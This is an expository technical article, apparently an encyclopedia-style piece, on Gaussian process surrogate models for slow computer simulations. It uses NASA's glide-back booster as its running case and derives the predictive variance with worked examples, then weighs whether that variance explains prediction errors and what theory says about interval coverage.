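# Gaussian process surrogate models and their uncertainty estimates as explanations

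## Surrogate models, Gaussian processes and two kinds of explanation

A Gaussian process surrogate is a statistical model that approximates a slow computer simulation. Engineers run the simulation at a limited number of input settings, fit the surrogate to the results, and use it to predict the simulation's output at other settings. Each prediction takes a fraction of a second and comes with a variance, a measure of how far the true output may be from the prediction. Many users use the variance to judge where to trust the surrogate.

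### A simulator that takes hours per run

The Langley Glide-Back Booster was a reusable rocket booster that NASA proposed but never flew. It had wings and a tail, and it was designed to glide home after a launch instead of parachuting into the sea. Re-entry is hard to recreate in a wind tunnel, so the designers relied on a computer simulator, whose output they wanted at many input settings. *Bayesian Treed Gaussian Process Models with an Application to Computer Modeling* (Gramacy and Lee, 2007) describes the simulator. It took a speed, an angle of attack and a sideslip angle, solved the equations of airflow over a mesh of 1.4 million cells, and returned six forces on the vehicle, of which lift mattered most. Each run took between five and twenty hours.

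The designers wanted to know the lift at every speed from Mach 0 to Mach 6 and every angle of attack from -5 to 30 degrees. A grid of 100 speeds and 100 angles, at each of six sideslip levels, would need 60,000 runs, which would take one machine at least 34 years. NASA made 3,041 runs, spreading the first batch evenly and placing most of the rest around Mach 1, the speed of sound, where the lift surface has a sharp ridge.

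A surrogate model fills in the surface between the runs. The engineers meant to use it to find design flaws and plan flight paths. They also needed it for emergencies. If some of the stabilising rockets failed, the booster might re-enter at an unplanned angle, and the ground crew would have to work out a new trajectory from predicted lift, perhaps in a region with few runs. NASA therefore asked for uncertainty estimates along with the predictions.

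*Four Motivating Datasets*, a chapter of Gramacy's textbook on surrogates, describes a second campaign with an improved solver. This time a surrogate's uncertainty also helped choose the inputs, with more runs where it was high. The campaign used 780 runs, about a quarter of the earlier number. If the variance had been misleading, those runs would have been at the wrong inputs.

### Two meanings of "surrogate"

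Palar, Saves and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations*, distinguish two meanings of "surrogate". In engineering, a surrogate is an emulator, a fast model that approximates the link between a simulator's inputs and outputs. In explainable machine learning, it is a simple proxy for a complicated model, such as a short decision tree with rules a person can follow, fitted to the outputs of a neural network.

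People build a proxy to be readable and accept some inaccuracy, whereas they build an emulator to be fast and accurate, and it may be as opaque as the simulator it replaces. Palar and colleagues count Gaussian processes, along with neural networks, among the flexible models that are hard to understand without further analysis. A Gaussian process surrogate therefore doesn't explain anything by being simple. If it offers an explanation of its own, the obvious candidate is its variance.

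### The Gaussian process in words

A Gaussian process (GP) describes uncertainty about a whole function, much as a normal distribution describes uncertainty about one number. O'Hagan's *Uncertainty in Computer Models* defines a GP as one in which the function's value at any single input has a normal distribution and its values at any finite set of inputs are jointly normal. To specify a GP, the modeller supplies a mean function, which gives the best guess at each input, and a covariance function, which determines how the values at different inputs vary together. These two functions form the prior, which describes what the modeller believes about the simulator before running it.

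Most of that belief sits in the kernel, the function that sets how strongly the outputs at two inputs are correlated. Gramacy and Lee use a standard family in which the correlation between inputs $x$ and $x'$ depends only on the distance between them:

$$K(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^{p}}{d}\right)$$

The exponent $p$, at most 2, governs smoothness. The parameter $d$ controls the length scale, which is roughly how far apart two inputs can be before their outputs are nearly unrelated. With $p = 2$ and $d = 1$, the correlation between two outputs is 0.78 when their inputs are half a unit apart, 0.37 at one unit and 0.02 at two units. With $d = 0.25$, the correlation falls to 0.02 at one unit, so each run carries information only half as far. A modeller can also give each input variable its own length scale, which makes sense if lift changes quickly with speed and slowly with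 sideslip.

Conditioning on the simulator runs keeps only those functions in the prior that agree with the observed outputs. If the simulator has no noise, the remaining functions all pass through the observed points and diverge between them. Their average at an untried input is the prediction, and their spread there is the predictive variance, for which the rules of the normal distribution give an exact formula. *Policy Robustness & Uncertainty in Model-based Decision Support for the Energy Transition* (2025), a study with emulators of future wind and solar capacity, relies on exact agreement at the known points and uncertainty that grows with distance from them.

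Modellers seldom know the length scale beforehand, so they usually estimate it and the kernel's other adjustable settings, or hyperparameters, by maximum likelihood, choosing the values that make the observed runs most probable. *Systematic Bayesian investigation of the (2+1)-flavor QCD phase transition* (2026), a study of matter governed by the strong nuclear force, shows how simple the procedure is. The physicists ran their model at 500 inputs, subtracted the average from each output, chose the length scale by maximum likelihood and applied the formula. They therefore used the same 500 runs to make the predictions and to estimate their uncertainty. An overestimate of the length scale would give each run too much influence on predictions at nearby inputs and tend to make the variance too small.

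The computing time for an exact GP fit grows with the cube of the number of runs, so doubling the runs makes the fit take about eight times as long. This is seldom a problem with slow simulators, because there are few runs to fit. *Connecting the forward problem to the inverse problem in uncertainty quantification* (2026), a study of an atmospheric model, used a GP because it had only on the order of a hundred runs. According to *Bayesian Inference of Expensive Simulators* (2026), GPs are the default surrogate in Bayesian optimisation, a family of methods that use the predictive distribution to decide which input to try next.

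The mathematics comes from mining. In the early 1950s Danie Krige, who studied ore data from South African gold mines, noticed that the blocks miners had picked out as rich turned out poorer than their samples had suggested. He corrected the estimates by pulling each block's average towards the average of the whole orebody, with a weight he found by linear regression. Georges Matheron, in France, generalised the idea around 1960. He gave every sample its own weight, chose the weights to minimise the variance of the estimation error, and called the method kriging in Krige's honour. The method also gave the minimised variance for each estimate, and mining engineers were soon printing its square root beside the estimate on their maps. Sacks, Welch and colleagues (1989) later extended the approach to simulators in *Design and Analysis of Computer Experiments*. They treated the output of a computer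 code as if it were one draw from a random process, with input settings in place of map coordinates. A fitted GP is now the canonical surrogate model, as Gramacy puts it in *Historical Perspective*, another chapter of his textbook.

### Epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

The probabilities in a GP describe our ignorance of a computer code's output, so they can apply even when the code is deterministic. Most of the codes that Sacks and colleagues had in mind are deterministic, meaning that the same inputs always give the same output. An engineer who has just started a ten-hour run still does not know the output, even though the code and the inputs already determine it.

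Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, so more simulator runs can reduce it. They cannot remove aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outputs themselves. A noise-free deterministic simulator has no such randomness, so all of its surrogate's predictive variance is epistemic. Running the simulator at a given input reduces the variance there to zero.

The output of real simulators can be noisy. The booster code was deterministic in theory, but its solver began from random starting conditions and sometimes stopped at a wrong answer that passed the automatic check. NASA's engineers told Gramacy and Lee that the solver could converge differently for inputs arbitrarily close together. A surrogate that passed exactly through every run would have reproduced these errors, so Gramacy and Lee added a "nugget" to the kernel, a small extra variance for each run that lets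 the surrogate smooth over a stray value. The atmospheric model in *Connecting the forward problem to the inverse problem in uncertainty quantification* has a similar problem, because an average over a limited period of simulated weather depends partly on which weather happened to occur. Gramacy points out in *Heteroskedasticity* that many simulators in the social and biological sciences are random by design.

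Authors use the two labels inconsistently. Palar and colleagues call the uncertainty of a surrogate's prediction aleatoric. Saves, Palar and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Modeling and Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Complex Systems*, reserve that word for noise in the simulator and call the surrogate's approximation error epistemic, although the two groups of authors largely overlap. The second usage is better, because "aleatoric" implies that further runs cannot reduce the uncertainty, and NASA's 780 extra runs were meant to do just that.

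In the *BACCO tutorial*, O'Hagan argues that almost all the uncertainties in analysing simulator outputs are epistemic, and he counts among them doubt about the correct inputs and about the gap between the simulator and the real world. The surrogate's predictive variance covers only the gap between the surrogate and the simulator, so a surrogate could match the booster code perfectly, with zero variance, and still predict the real booster's behaviour incorrectly.

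### Calibration and coverage

Suppose a surrogate gives an 80% interval for the lift at each of ten untried inputs, and the engineers then do the ten runs. Coverage is the share of true values that fall inside their intervals. If eight do, coverage is 80%, which matches the stated probability. This agreement between stated probabilities and observed frequencies is called calibration. If only five values fall inside, the intervals look too narrow and the surrogate overconfident. Ten is a small sample, though. If the outcomes are independent, perfectly calibrated intervals will contain exactly eight of the ten true values only about 30% of the time, and all ten about 11% of the time.

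Coverage is also an average over the inputs the engineers chose to test. The eight hits might lie in the smooth region at high speed and both misses on the ridge at Mach one. The tally would look perfect even though the intervals had failed in the region that worried the engineers most.

Saves and colleagues check the size of the variance directly. They divide each squared error by the predictive variance at that input, average the ratios, and take the absolute value of the logarithm. A result near zero means errors and variances agree on average. If every error were twice the predictive standard deviation, the average ratio would be 4 and the score about 1.39. Errors of half the standard deviation give a ratio of one quarter and the same score, so readers need the average ratio itself to tell whether a surrogate is overconfident or too cautious.

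How accurate a GP's uncertainty estimates must be depends on how they are used. *ELMO* (2026), a surrogate workflow for predicting the stability of the edge of a fusion plasma, uses the GP's uncertainty only as a relative indicator and to pick the next training cases from a pool. For that purpose the variance only has to rank the inputs correctly, which it can do even if it is wrong by a constant factor everywhere. *Systematic Bayesian investigation of the (2+1)-flavor QCD phase transition* credits the GP with "rigorous quantification of predictive uncertainty", a much stronger claim that requires the uncertainty values themselves to be right.

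"Calibration" has a second meaning in this literature. Kennedy and O'Hagan's *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001) uses it to mean adjusting a simulator's unknown parameters until its output fits physical observations. *A Framework for the Bayesian Calibration of Complex and Data-Scarce Models* (2026) uses the word in the same sense, with a GP surrogate as one of its tools. A surrogate used for this kind of calibration can still be badly calibrated in the statistical sense.

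### Intrinsic explanations and post-hoc methods

Saves and colleagues distinguish two kinds of model explanation by when they arise. An intrinsic explanation comes from the model's own structure. In a linear regression, for example, the coefficient on speed is the effect of speed on the prediction. A post-hoc explanation comes from a method applied after training, often to a model that nobody can interpret directly. Many such methods produce an attribution, which divides the model's output among its input variables.

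Uncertainty estimates can also be intrinsic to a model or added afterwards. A GP's variance is intrinsic because it comes from the same calculation as the prediction. For models without a built-in estimate, Palar and colleagues point to techniques such as the bootstrap, which refits the model on resampled data, and conformal prediction, which sets the width of intervals from the errors on held-out cases. Whether the GP's variance is also an explanation is disputed. Palar and colleagues give it as an example of a model-specific explainability method, but they also warn readers not to confuse explainability with uncertainty quantification.

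If the variance for the booster is high at some speed and angle because the nearest run is far away, an engineer can see the cause and knows that another run would reduce it. At the Mach one ridge, however, predictions can be poor even with runs close by. In *Adaptive design and analysis of supercomputer experiments* (2008), Gramacy and Lee observe that a GP with one kernel for the whole input space bases its predictive error on where the runs are and on a single overall measure of misfit, and that for the booster it would have given fairly uniform uncertainty everywhere. They call this limitation unacceptable for flows that behave so differently below and above the speed of sound. They instead split the input space into regions, fitted a separate GP in each, and averaged over many possible splits, so that the variance could rise where the surface was rough.

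An engineer who relies on a GP surrogate therefore needs to know whether its errors are large where its variance is high, and whether they can use the variance to find what causes those errors.

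## How the predictive variance is computed and what it says

A Gaussian process surrogate's predictive variance depends on the kernel, the inputs of the simulator runs and the input where the engineer wants a prediction. The outputs of the runs do not appear in the formula. An engineer can therefore trace a high variance back to gaps between the runs, but unusual simulator outputs do not change the variance until the modeller refits the kernel.

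### Conditioning on the runs

Suppose a noise-free simulator has produced outputs at $n$ inputs. Let $\mathbf f$ be the list of those outputs and $f(x)$ the unknown output at a new input $x$. Modellers often subtract the average output first, so that the prior mean can be zero. Under the GP, $f(x)$ and $\mathbf f$ are then jointly normal:

$$\begin{pmatrix} f(x)\\ \mathbf f\end{pmatrix}\sim\mathcal N\left(\mathbf 0,\ \begin{pmatrix} k(x,x)&\mathbf k^\top\\ \mathbf k&K\end{pmatrix}\right)$$

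The kernel gives the prior variance $k(x,x)$ at $x$, the vector $\mathbf k$ of covariances between $f(x)$ and each run's output, and the matrix $K$ of covariances among the runs' outputs.

To condition on the runs, write $f(x)$ as a weighted sum of the outputs plus a remainder, $f(x)=\mathbf w^\top\mathbf f+r$, and choose the weights so that $r$ has zero covariance with every run. That covariance is $\mathbf k-K\mathbf w$, so the weights must be $\mathbf w=K^{-1}\mathbf k$. For jointly normal quantities, zero covariance implies independence, and the observed outputs carry no information about $r$. Once the runs have finished, $\mathbf w^\top\mathbf f$ is a known number and the only uncertainty left is the variance of $r$. The prediction and its variance are therefore

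$$m(x)=\mathbf k^\top K^{-1}\mathbf f,\qquad \sigma^2(x)=k(x,x)-\mathbf k^\top K^{-1}\mathbf k.$$

*Regression*, a chapter of Rasmussen and Williams's textbook on Gaussian processes, describes the variance as the prior variance minus a positive term for the information in the observations. That term contains no outputs, which Gramacy finds curious in *Gaussian Process Regression*, another chapter of his textbook on surrogates. The outputs are absent because $r$ is independent of them, as the derivation shows. This is a special property of the normal distribution.

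With a single run, the reduction in variance depends on the squared correlation between the output at $x$ and the output of the run, as *Bayesian optimization for materials design* (2015) explains. If the prior variance is 1 and the correlation is 0.9, the run reduces the variance by 0.81. With several runs, those close together carry much of the same information, and the matrix $K^{-1}$ prevents double counting.

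If the outputs contain independent noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$, the modeller replaces $K$ with $K+\sigma_n^2 I$, which adds the noise variance to each run's own variance. The nugget in the booster surrogate does this. Each run becomes less informative, so the formula subtracts less, and the variance no longer falls to zero at a run. The resulting variance measures uncertainty about the underlying function. To get the variance for the output of another noisy run, the modeller adds $\sigma_n^2$.

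In practice, software avoids inverting the matrix. For $n$ runs, the algorithm in *Regression* factors it once, which takes about $n^3/6$ operations, and then uses about $n^2/2$ for each variance. With 100 runs, that is roughly 167,000 operations for the factoring and 5,000 for each new input.

### An example with two runs

Take the kernel $k(x,x')=\exp(-(x-x')^2/2)$, which has a prior variance and a length scale of 1, and suppose there are noise-free runs at 0 and 1. The correlation between the two runs is $e^{-1/2}=0.6065$. A query at 0.5 lies half a unit from each, so its covariance with each is $e^{-1/8}=0.8825$:

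$$K=\begin{pmatrix}1&0.6065\\0.6065&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad \mathbf k=\begin{pmatrix}0.8825\\0.8825\end{pmatrix}$$

By symmetry both runs get the same weight, $0.8825/(1+0.6065)=0.5493$. The term to subtract is $2\times0.5493\times0.8825=0.9695$, which leaves a variance of 0.0305 and a predictive standard deviation of 0.17. Either run alone would have reduced the variance by $0.8825^2=0.78$. Adding the two reductions would give 1.56, more than the prior variance of 1, which shows how much the information from the two runs overlaps.

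At $x=3$ the covariances with the two runs are only 0.0111 and 0.1353. The runs reduce the variance by 0.026, to 0.974, so the standard deviation is 0.99. Farther out, the surrogate returns to its prior and the standard deviation levels off at 1, its value before any runs. An engineer therefore cannot use the standard deviation to tell a query at 5 from one at 50.

Changing the outputs moves the predictions a long way and leaves both standard deviations where they were:

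| Outputs at 0 and 1 | Prediction at 0.5 | Standard deviation at 0.5 | Prediction at 3 | Standard deviation at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1.65 | 0.17 | 0.29 | 0.99 |
| 10 and −30 | −10.99 | 0.17 | −7.23 | 0.99 |

Two very different functions get intervals of the same width if the runs use the same inputs, which Karvonen, Wynne and colleagues (2020) call "clearly undesirable" in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Uncertainty Quantification for Gaussian Process Approximation*.

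A noise variance of 0.1 raises the standard deviation at 0.5 to 0.30 and increases it from zero to 0.29 at the run at 0. The standard deviation for the output of a new noisy run at 0.5 is 0.43.

### What one more run would change

Because the variance does not depend on outputs, an engineer can work out how much a further run would reduce it before doing the run. Chevalier and Ginsbourger (2012), in *Corrected Kriging update formulae for batch-sequential data assimilation*, prove a formula for any number of new runs. For a single noise-free run at $x'$ it becomes

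$$\sigma^2_{\text{new}}(x)=\sigma^2(x)-\frac{c(x,x')^2}{\sigma^2(x')},\qquad c(x,x')=k(x,x')-\mathbf k(x)^\top K^{-1}\mathbf k(x').$$

Here $c(x,x')$ is the covariance between the outputs at $x$ and $x'$ that remains after the existing runs. A new run helps most if its output is still uncertain and strongly correlated with the output of interest. *Robust Maximization of Non-Submodular Objectives* (2018) gives the formula for noisy runs, which adds the noise variance to the denominator in the case of a single new run.

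In the example, consider a run at 2 and its effect at 3. The remaining covariance between the two outputs is 0.498 and the variance at 2 is 0.547, so the run would remove about 0.45 of the variance at 3. Other candidates do less:

| Further run at | Variance at 3 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.97 |
| 0.5 | 0.93 |
| 4 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 0.52 |

The inputs 2 and 4 are equally far from 3, but the run at 2 helps more. Together with the run at 1, it gives information about the function's slope that can be used to extrapolate to 3.

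These figures give a counterfactual explanation, which names a change that would have altered the result. The variance at 3 is 0.97 because no run is near it, and a run at 2 would have reduced it to 0.52. This explanation is exact and easy to act on, but the calculation holds the hyperparameters fixed. If the modeller re-estimates them after the run, the variance can end up higher than before. The explanation also covers only the variance, and the actual error at 3 may fall by more or less.

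Methods for choosing runs already use such calculations. *Advances in the Design of Gaussian Processes as Surrogate Models* describes a criterion, due to Cohn, that selects the run that would most reduce the average variance over a grid of inputs. *Active Learning for Data-Efficient Calibration of Stochastic Simulation Models* (2026) derives the variance that would result from running the simulator again at an input already tried, which is useful when the simulator's output is random. In *Model-based Design for GPs*, Gramacy warns that these choices depend on the kernel settings, which modellers often get wrong before they have data. One remedy is to start with a small set of evenly spread runs and estimate the settings from those, although Gramacy notes that spreading the runs out biases the estimates towards long length scales.

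Each existing run's contribution to reducing the variance is harder to explain. Chevalier and Ginsbourger corrected an earlier formula that added up separate contributions from each new run and ignored the covariances between them. In their counterexample, which uses a different kernel and has runs at ½ and 1, the correct variance at ¾ is 1/8, but the faulty formula gives 3/8. Because the runs' contributions overlap, the credit each run gets also depends on the order in which they are counted. In the earlier two-run example, whichever run comes first removes 0.78 of the variance at 0.5, and the other then removes 0.19, although their positions are symmetric. Dividing the credit between them needs a further rule, such as averaging over orders, as Shapley values do.

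### Distance along each input

With a separate length scale $\ell_j$ for each input $j$, the kernel from the example becomes

$$k(\mathbf x,\mathbf x')=\exp\left(-\frac12\sum_j\frac{(x_j-x'_j)^2}{\ell_j^2}\right)$$

Holzenkamp, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of uncertainty estimations for Gaussian process regression*, use this kernel to predict the energies of molecules, with a length scale for each feature describing the arrangement of the atoms. Pion and Vazquez (2024), in *Gaussian process interpolation with conformal prediction*, use the same scaled distance in a different family of kernels. The square of this distance is the sum of the squared differences in each input, measured in units of that input's length scale, so its terms show which input separates a query from a run.

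Suppose the length scales in a booster-like problem were 0.5 for the Mach number and 5 degrees for the sideslip angle, and the only run differed from the query by 1 in Mach number and 2 degrees in sideslip angle. The scaled differences are 2 and 0.4, and their squares are 4 and 0.16. Mach number therefore accounts for 96% of the squared distance, even though the raw difference in angle is larger. With a prior variance of 1, the variance at the query is 0.98. Moving the query to the run's angle would leave the variance at 0.98, but moving it to the run's Mach number would reduce it to 0.15, so the engineer can tell that the variance is high because there is no run at the query's Mach number.

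With many runs, the nearest one may not fully explain the variance, which depends on all of them together. The engineer can still change one coordinate of the query at a time and recompute the variance with the full formula. However, the result is reliable only if the length scales are. If the modeller has overestimated the length scale for speed, a query at an untried speed will look close to the data.

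Length scales also affect where the runs should go. Gramacy searched for the most informative set of 25 inputs in two dimensions, with the length-scale parameter five times larger for the second input than for the first. The resulting design had more distinct values of the first input, because outputs lose correlation faster in that direction and runs need to be closer together.

### The variance as a bound on the worst error

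The predictive standard deviation also has a meaning that doesn't involve probability. In *Gaussian Processes and Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, Kanagawa, Hennig and colleagues (2025) consider the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space, which is the set of all weighted sums of bumps $k(\cdot,x_i)$ centred on different inputs, together with the limits of such sums. Every function in this space has a norm, which grows as the function becomes larger or more wiggly. For a sum of bumps with weights $a_i$, the squared norm is $\sum_{i,j}a_ia_jk(x_i,x_j)$.

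Kanagawa and colleagues show that, for noise-free runs, the predictive standard deviation at $x$ equals the largest error the surrogate can make there on any function with a norm of at most 1. For other functions in the space, the bound grows in proportion to the norm:

$$|f(x)-m(x)|\le\lVert f\rVert\,\sigma(x)$$

In the two-run example, the prediction error for a function of norm 1 is at most 0.17 at input 0.5 and at most 0.99 at input 3. For a function of norm 10, the limits are 1.7 and 9.9. Unlike a 95% interval, this bound holds for every function of the given norm.

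This holds because the standard deviation is the distance, in the norm, between the bump centred on $x$ and the closest combination of bumps centred on the runs. If the runs' bumps can nearly reproduce the one at $x$, the runs' outputs nearly determine the output at $x$. *Optimisation & Generalisation in Networks of Neurons* (2022) gives the same interpretation and a tighter bound, which replaces the norm of the true function with a constant that depends on how far that norm exceeds the norm of the surrogate's prediction. For example, if the runs' outputs are 1 and 2, the prediction has norm 2.02. If the true function has norm 3, the constant is $\sqrt{3^2-2.02^2}=2.22$, so the error at 0.5 is at most 0.39, compared with 0.52 under the simpler bound.

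Nobody knows the norm of the true function. The runs show that it is at least 2.02, but they give no upper limit, because the function could vary by any amount between them. To use the bound, an engineer has to assume a limit, much as a Bayesian has to assume a prior. The two readings also cover different functions. As Kanagawa and colleagues point out, a function drawn at random from the GP almost never belongs to the kernel's space if that space has infinitely many dimensions, because random draws are slightly too rough.

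Both readings depend on how smooth the kernel is. With the rougher kernel $\exp(-|x-x'|)$ and the same two runs, the standard deviation at 0.5 is 0.68, four times the earlier figure. For Matérn kernels, a common family with an adjustable order of smoothness $\alpha$, Kanagawa and colleagues give a bound on the standard deviation that is proportional to $h^{\alpha}$, where $h$ is the radius of the largest hole between runs near the query. Halving $h$ divides the bound by 1.4 when $\alpha$ is 0.5 and by 5.7 when it is 2.5. They warn that a smooth kernel's smaller standard deviation does not make it the better choice, because the true function may be rougher than the kernel implies.

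### A spike between the runs

Suppose the true function is close to the surrogate's prediction except for a narrow spike at 0.5, five units high. The spike is too narrow to affect the outputs at 0 and 1, so the prediction at 0.5 is still 1.65, with a standard deviation of 0.17. The error there is about 5, or 29 standard deviations. The worst-case bound doesn't apply, because this kernel generates only very smooth functions, which can't have a spike that narrow.

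No method could detect the spike from two runs that miss it. But even when a run hits the spike, the GP's predictive variance does not depend on the output if the hyperparameters are fixed. Suppose the engineers now run the simulator at 0.5 and get 6.65, which is 29 standard deviations from the prediction. The standard deviation at 0.25 falls from 0.13 to 0.02, exactly as it would have if the output had matched the prediction. An engineer would take such a large miss as a reason to distrust the surrogate nearby, yet its stated uncertainty there has fallen.

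With fixed hyperparameters, the variance shows where runs are missing, with gaps measured on the kernel's scale. High variance in a gap is a sound reason to doubt the prediction there, but the variance cannot show that the function has already violated the kernel's assumptions, as lift does at the booster's Mach 1 ridge.

### How the outputs affect the variance

Outputs can affect the variance only through the hyperparameters. Pion and Vazquez consider such a dependence obviously desirable, and note that modellers usually obtain it by maximum likelihood or by cross-validation, which tests each setting on held-out runs. For noise-free runs, the quantity to maximise is

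$$\log p(\mathbf f)=-\tfrac12\,\mathbf f^\top K^{-1}\mathbf f-\tfrac12\log|K|-\tfrac n2\log2\pi.$$

The first term is low when the outputs are too large or too irregular for the kernel. The second penalises kernels that allow a very wide range of outputs.

The simplest hyperparameter is an overall scale. If $K=\tau^2C$, where $C$ holds correlations, the maximum-likelihood estimate is $\hat\tau^2=\mathbf f^\top C^{-1}\mathbf f/n$. The scale doesn't change the prediction, but it multiplies every predictive variance by the same number. For the outputs 1 and 2, $\hat\tau$ is 1.43, and the standard deviations at 0.5 and 3 become 0.25 and 1.41. For the outputs 10 and −30, $\hat\tau$ is 32.8, and the standard deviations become 5.7 and 32.4. The intervals now reflect the size of the outputs, but the standard deviation at 3 is still 5.7 times the one at 0.5.

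Gramacy's chapter on GP regression shows why the scale matters. He fitted a GP with a scale of 1 to eight points on a sine wave with an amplitude of 5. The predictions were almost perfect, but the intervals were too narrow, and the true curve fell outside them near the edges. When he estimated the scale instead, the GP implied an amplitude of about 5.5, and a measure of the errors relative to the stated uncertainty fell from 6.3 to 2.3.

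But a single scale cannot put the extra uncertainty in the right place. After the run that hits the spike, $\hat\tau$ rises from 1.43 to 16.6. At 0.25, beside the spike, the standard deviation rises only from 0.18 to 0.31, while at 3, far from the spike, it rises from 1.41 to 16. An engineer who looked only at the variance would conclude that the problem was at 3.

Estimating the length scale as well gives the outputs more influence, but it brings another ambiguity, because the same variation can be fitted as signal or as noise. Rasmussen and Williams generated noisy data from a GP with a length scale of 1 and a noise standard deviation of 0.1, then refitted the other settings with the wrong length scale. With a length scale of 0.3, the fitted noise fell to 0.00005 and the error bars grew rapidly away from the data. With a length scale of 3, the fitted noise rose to 0.89 and the surrogate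 modelled most of the variation as random. From the same data, an engineer using the first fit would order more runs, while one using the second would conclude that runs at new inputs would teach them little. The likelihood clearly favoured the true settings here, but it may do so less clearly with few runs, and even a well-fitted kernel can give intervals with the wrong coverage.

### Letting the kernel or the noise vary

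A stationary kernel depends only on the difference between two inputs, so it applies the same scale and length scales everywhere. Gramacy regards stationarity as one of only two serious problems with GPs in practice, along with computing time. A non-stationary model, such as Gramacy and Lee's region-by-region model of the booster, lets these settings vary across the input space. The outputs still affect the variance only through the hyperparameters, but each region has its own set. If the interval from 0 to 1 had its own scale, the run on the spike would widen the intervals there without changing the one at 3. With the original two runs, setting the length scale to 0.25 between 0 and 1 would raise the standard deviation at 0.5 from 0.17 to 0.98.

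This flexibility leaves fewer runs for estimating each region's settings. It also helps only after some runs have landed where the function is rough. With runs only at 0 and 1, nobody would have a reason to shorten the length scale between them.

A second remedy lets the noise variance depend on the input, which suits simulators that are more random in some conditions than in others. In *Heteroskedasticity*, Gramacy suggests that a modeller who uses a GP for the average output could use one for its variance too. *Scalable Heteroskedastic Gaussian Process Models for Large Inhomogeneous Datasets* (Potter, Moran and colleagues, 2026) uses a faster method, since earlier ones are slow on large datasets or need repeated runs at the same input. The method fits a GP to the data, takes the logarithm of the squared residuals with a small correction for stability, and smooths the result across the inputs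 to estimate the noise variance at each one. It then refits the GP with those estimates and repeats the cycle. Large residuals in one region raise the estimated noise there, so the outputs affect the uncertainty locally.

Potter and colleagues keep this noise variance separate from the GP's own predictive variance, which still measures the lack of runs. They acknowledge that residuals reflect errors in the fitted average as well as noise. If the GP has smoothed over a real ridge, the residuals along it can look like noise, and an engineer may accept an error as random when a few more runs would have removed it. For a deterministic simulator without a nugget, the surrogate passes through every run, so all the residuals are zero and the method has no information to use.

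## What has been proved about calibration

If a simulator's function were a random draw from the Gaussian process prior, 95% intervals would provably contain the truth 95% of the time. But a user has one particular simulator, and the guarantees proved for a single fixed function are much weaker. Coverage then depends mainly on whether the kernel is smoother than the function. A rougher kernel tends to give intervals that are a little too wide, while a smoother one can give intervals that almost never contain the truth.

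### Three meanings of "calibrated"

A claim of 95% coverage has to specify what varies: the function, the data or the test input.

Suppose first that the function varies, and that the prior describes how. Given any set of outputs $\mathbf f$, the value $f(x)$ is then normal with mean $m(x)$ and variance $\sigma^2(x)$, so

$$P\big(|f(x)-m(x)|\le 1.96\,\sigma(x)\ \big|\ \mathbf f\big)=0.95.$$

The probability is 0.95 for every possible set of outputs, so it is also 0.95 on average over them, at every input and for any number of runs. Wang (2020), in *On the Inference of Applying Gaussian Process Modeling to a Deterministic Function*, adds that with noise-free runs, the ratio of typical error to interval width is the same constant for any number of runs.

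Statisticians more often keep the function fixed and imagine collecting the data again, with new noise each time. Take a single noisy run at the input of interest, with a prior variance of 1 and a noise variance of 1. If the output is $y$, the prediction is $y/2$, the predictive variance is 1/2, and the 95% interval is $y/2\pm1.39$. How often that interval contains the true value depends on what the true value is:

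| True value | Coverage of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 0 | 99.4% |
| 1 | 96.2% |
| 2 | 78.0% |
| 3 | 41.0% |

The coverage averages exactly 95% over values drawn from the prior. A value of 3 is rare under the prior, so its poor coverage hardly affects the average, but a user whose simulator has that value gets 41% coverage.

The prediction varies between repeats with a variance of only 1/4, half the stated variance, which makes the interval too wide. But the prior also biases the prediction by pulling it halfway to zero. When the true value is 0, there is no bias, so the interval covers it too often. A true value of 3 gives a bias of 1.5, more than the interval's half-width.

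Rerunning a deterministic simulator at the same inputs gives the same data, so the interval at a given input either always contains the true output or never does. *Design-marginal calibration of Gaussian process predictive distributions* (Pion and Vazquez, 2025) therefore keeps the function and the runs fixed and varies only the test input. Coverage is then the share of test inputs, drawn from a stated distribution, at which the interval contains the true output, as in the earlier check of ten lift intervals.

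Pion and Vazquez argue that a single true value at a single input cannot refute a GP. A normal distribution gives some probability to every interval of values, so no finite output is impossible, and a 95% interval is expected to miss sometimes. A single miss can still be overwhelming evidence against the kernel. The spike in the earlier example lay 29 standard deviations from the prediction, and a miss that large has a probability of about $10^{-184}$ under the surrogate. But estimating how often the intervals fail at other inputs requires a sample of inputs.

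The share of inputs covered is also hard to analyse mathematically. Wang considered this measure but chose another, because the set of inputs where the intervals contain the true value can have a very irregular shape. Most theorems therefore concern coverage over repeated draws of the data, or the size of the error relative to the standard deviation.

### Noisy data and a kernel of fixed smoothness

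Yang, Bhattacharya and Pati (2017), in *Frequentist coverage and sup-norm convergence rate in Gaussian process regression*, study one fixed function observed with noise at random inputs between 0 and 1. They assume that the modeller knows the noise variance, uses a kernel of fixed smoothness, such as a Matérn kernel, and adjusts its overall scale to the amount of data. Smoothness here means roughly how many derivatives a function has. For the interval at a single input, they find three outcomes as data accumulate:

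- If the function is smoother than the prior, coverage settles between the stated level and 100%.
- If the two are equally smooth, coverage can take any value, depending on the function.
- If the function is rougher than the prior, coverage can fall to zero, and for some functions it does so at every input.

Coverage again depends on the balance between surplus width and bias. Fitting a GP to noisy data keeps the function's slow variations but smooths out the fast ones along with the noise, which creates the bias. When the function is smoother than the prior, it has little fast variation, so the bias shrinks faster than the standard deviation and only the surplus width remains. For a prior with smoothness 2, Yang and colleagues' formula gives a stated variance that is 4/3 of the variance between repeats. A 95% interval then extends 2.26 true standard deviations on each side instead of 1.96,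 and its coverage is 97.6%. When the function is rougher than the prior, the bias shrinks more slowly than the standard deviation, so the interval narrows around the wrong value.

Yang and colleagues proved matching results for bands, which must contain the function at all inputs at once. They also simulated 1,000 datasets for each of several kernels. With 200 observations and two kernels slightly rougher than the function, 90% bands contained the whole function in 94% and 99% of datasets. With a kernel about one derivative too smooth, the bands never contained the whole function, even with 2,000 observations.

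The theorems apply to large samples, so they don't give the coverage a user would get from 50 noisy runs. But if the user is unsure how smooth the simulator's output is, the rougher kernel is safer, because too rough a kernel makes the intervals somewhat wider, while too smooth a kernel can reduce their coverage to zero.

### Whether more data can repair the wrong smoothness

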